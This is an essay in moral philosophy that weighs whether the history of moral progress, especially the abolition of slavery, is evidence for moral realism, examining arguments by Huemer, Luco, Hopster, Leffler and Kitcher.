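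Historians have long argued about how much moral opinion contributed to British abolition. In 1944 Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery largely because its sugar colonies were losing their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned it in 1807. If Drescher is right, economic self-interest does not explain the ban. But the campaigners could have been moved by religion, sympathy, national pride or fear of another slave revolt like the one in Saint-Domingue, and they could have had any of these motives without detecting a moral fact.

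These events suggest that conversation is only part of the explanation, because many owners gave way to force or money. They also help explain how anyone could have known that slavery was wrong, since the evidence was in the lives of the enslaved and free people had only to take it seriously. But people can object to their own enslavement without objecting to slavery itself. In 1739, communities of escaped slaves in Jamaica signed treaties promising to return later runaways. The Massachusetts petitioners went further when they claimed a right that belonged to everyone.

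### What should a realist expect to find?

Realists can argue from how disagreements end, without needing a moment of discovery like the one Kitcher looks for. As Albersmeier notes, agreement that people have *achieved* is better evidence for realism than agreement alone, which might only show that they share a bias. If people start with opposed views and argue their way to the same one, they seem more likely to have discovered something. Michael Smith once made this kind of argument, and expected rational, fully informed people to resolve current disagreements in the same way. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* replies that people may also come to agree without reasoning their way there, for example because one side has fewer children or loses a war. A realist would then have to show, case by case, that people changed their minds for the right reasons.

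Other realists think that moral facts bring about progress. Andrés Luco defends this claim for natural moral facts. On a view like his, the injustice of slavery consists of ordinary facts about how it treats people, and those facts help explain why it ended. In Saint-Domingue, for example, people who were being worked to death for somebody else's profit had strong reasons to revolt, and their revolt helped end slavery there. This explanation requires no special moral sense, and it gives the enslaved a much larger part in ending slavery than Kitcher does.

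An anti-realist can accept every step of this and say that the explanation is the brutality and the rebels' wish to be free. Luco's best answer is probably that "injustice" picks out a pattern. Slavery, serfdom and caste differ in many ways, but all impose burdens on people who get little in return, and this may be why all provoke resistance. That generalisation seems useful, though rather loose, since many such orders lasted for centuries. An anti-realist can use it too, but still disagrees with Luco about whether calling the pattern unjust describes it further or condemns it, and the history of slavery does not settle that.

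### Is liberalism winning because it is true?

Michael Huemer makes the most ambitious argument from moral progress to realism in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He thinks that humans have been moving towards it for thousands of years, and fastest in the last two hundred.

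His evidence covers many subjects. In small-scale societies without a state, he reports, between 10% and 30% of deaths come at the hands of other people. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Torture was once a normal way to investigate a crime. In 1804 the sitting vice president of the United States killed a former treasury secretary in a duel over some disparaging remarks. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half were by the time Huemer wrote. Slavery is now illegal everywhere. His argument runs roughly as follows:

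1. These changes fit together, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society, so they are not a random walk.
2. Natural selection cannot explain them, because they happened too fast. No gene for racism vanished from the American population in the 1960s.
3. Saying that cultures changed only restates what needs explaining, and a separate cause for each change would make it a coincidence that they all went the same way.
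4. Where there are facts to discover, as in astronomy, societies begin with very different beliefs and gradually converge.
5. If liberalism is correct and people have some imperfect ability to recognise this, we should expect the same pattern in ethics.
6. The best explanation of the trend is therefore that liberalism is correct.

Huemer adds that illiberal beliefs look like products of bias. We can easily explain why evolution or culture would lead people to think that their own tribe matters most, but it is harder to explain why either would lead them to think that everyone matters equally. This also gives him an answer to Street's evolutionary dilemma. He can accept that natural selection distorted many of our values and say that liberal values are the ones that remain after we correct for the distortion.

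Huemer thinks people know some moral facts by intuition, much as they know mathematical truths, though he does not think moral facts cause anything. Some people are more sensitive to these truths, or less biased, than others. They can persuade their society to change its beliefs a little, and the next reformers start from there.

The first step seems right if it means that the trend is not pure drift. Ten independent norms would not all reverse in the liberal direction by drift alone, one after another, and then stay there. But the norms Huemer lists are not independent. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Lucretia Mott met in 1840 at an anti-slavery convention in London that refused to seat women as delegates, and eight years later they helped organise the first women's rights convention in the United States. Once people have accepted an argument for equality in one case, others will ask them to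 apply it to the next, so the resemblance between the changes need not be a coincidence.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that anti-realists can explain the history better than Huemer can. He mentions several causes that could have worked together:

- People learn values from those around them, so values that take hold can spread widely.
- Societies have come to have similar technologies and economies.
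- They have learned from disasters in their own past.
- They have removed inconsistencies in what they already believed.
- As they have become more connected, they have needed norms that allow strangers to cooperate.

Each cause on Hopster's list has some support in the history of abolition. For instance, the Germantown protest and the Massachusetts petition both pointed out inconsistencies. But the list is long enough to fit almost any outcome, and Hopster's case would be stronger if he could show how much each cause contributed.

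*Testing Moral Progress* proposes a simpler explanation, that values change in fairly predictable ways as societies grow richer. Huemer anticipates something like this and objects that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure but not at all liberal. The paper replies that being rich and living in a rich society can have different effects. Rich people save more than their neighbours, for example, but rich societies do not save more than poor ones. The paper also questions whether values have converged at all. They could have changed everywhere without becoming more alike, and opinions may vary as much now as they did thousands of years ago.

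### The argument from contingency

Olof Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, accepts that there has been moral progress and turns it against realists like Huemer. Leffler calls an influence on our moral views contingent if it does not reliably connect them with moral truths that are independent of minds and cause nothing. Copying one's friends is an example, and so is reasoning from values that one merely happens to hold. The argument extends Street's dilemma from evolution to history:

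1. Contingent influences have shaped our moral views to a large extent.
2. These influences are either connected with the independent moral truths or they are not.
3. If they are not, they have almost certainly led us away from those truths.
4. If they are, a good explanation of moral progress should mention the connection, and it is unlikely that any does.
5. Either way, we do not know the independent moral truths.

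Progress itself supports the first step, because views about slavery or democracy have changed so fast, and depended so much on new ideas and institutions, that evolution can explain at most the broad tendencies behind them. Leffler defends the fourth step by treating moral progress as a subject for social science. For example, we can test whether trade makes people in different countries think better of one another, and whether this makes them more peaceful, by looking at what happens when trade increases or declines. Huemer's explanation is harder to test, because he does not say when reformers will recognise a truth, or how an observer could tell whether they have recognised a truth or become convinced of a falsehood.

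Huemer could answer that the same standard would rule out mathematics. Numbers cause nothing, yet surely people everywhere accept that seven and five make twelve partly because it is true. But people who add badly run out of money or build bridges that fall down, and failures like these correct them. For the comparison to hold, Huemer would need to find something that regularly corrects people who get morality wrong. The obvious candidates are revolts, complaints and failures of cooperation, which his opponents use to explain progress without moral intuition.

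Leffler's argument is narrower than a general case for anti-realism. It does not challenge realists who, like Luco, think that moral facts are natural and have effects, nor does it challenge quasi-realists or Kantian constructivists. Leffler also thinks that error theorists and extreme relativists cannot explain progress, because on their views there are no moral truths for people to come to know. Sodoma would disagree about some relativists, because if a community's norms can serve their purpose better or worse, its members can make progress without converging on anything that holds for everyone. *Moral Teleology* goes further against realism than Leffler does, arguing that cultural evolution explains modern moral improvements and that realists cannot account for them.

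### What would each explanation lead us to expect about reversals?

Someone in 1750 who surveyed the history of slavery would have had little reason to predict its abolition. Slavery had largely disappeared from north-western Europe during the Middle Ages, but Europeans then built it up again in the Americas, where by 1750 it had been growing for more than two centuries. They and their descendants eventually shipped about 12.5 million Africans across the Atlantic. Huemer's trend looks much steadier today than it would have in 1750, partly because of the hindsight effect that the ten norms illustrate.

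| Explanation | When reversals should happen | How this fits the history of slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | At any time, for no reason | Badly, because abolition spread to every country |
| Huemer's intuitions of liberal truth | When bias or force gets the better of insight, but the trend should later resume | Fairly well since 1800, less well from 1500 to 1750 |
| Natural moral facts as causes | When the people in power can contain the resistance that injustice provokes | Well in Saint-Domingue, though it does not tell us how long injustice can last |
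| Social causes such as trade and wealth | When the conditions that favour liberal values get worse, or new ones reward coercion | Well for the plantations, where land was plentiful and labour scarce, but less well for some rich countries |

The last row gives a reason to doubt the simplest version of the wealth explanation. Nazi Germany was one of the most industrialised countries in the world when it forced millions of foreigners to work for it. Its leaders had come to power during an economic crisis, which supports the explanation a little, but the country was still far richer than most societies that have had no slaves. Hopster can add that people learned from this disaster. Huemer can say that bias prevailed for twelve years and was then overcome. But it was overcome because other countries defeated Germany in a war, and it is hard to see how moral intuition contributed except by giving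 some of their soldiers a reason to fight.

On Kitcher's view, people go backwards morally whenever they bring back a problem that their norms had dealt with, and this becomes easier when they stop listening to the people who have the problem. He doesn't predict how often this will happen. Before restoring slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802, Napoleon consulted planters but not the people he was about to enslave again. A realist can say that France moved away from a moral truth it had recognised eight years earlier. Kitcher can say that France brought back an old altruism failure, and a quasi-realist can condemn the decision, so none of them has to treat it as mere change.

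They differ more about the future. If Huemer is right, people who value equality can expect the trend to continue in the long run, because reformers will keep recognising the same truths. If the trend depends on trade, schooling and the power of badly treated people to make trouble, it will last only as long as those conditions do.
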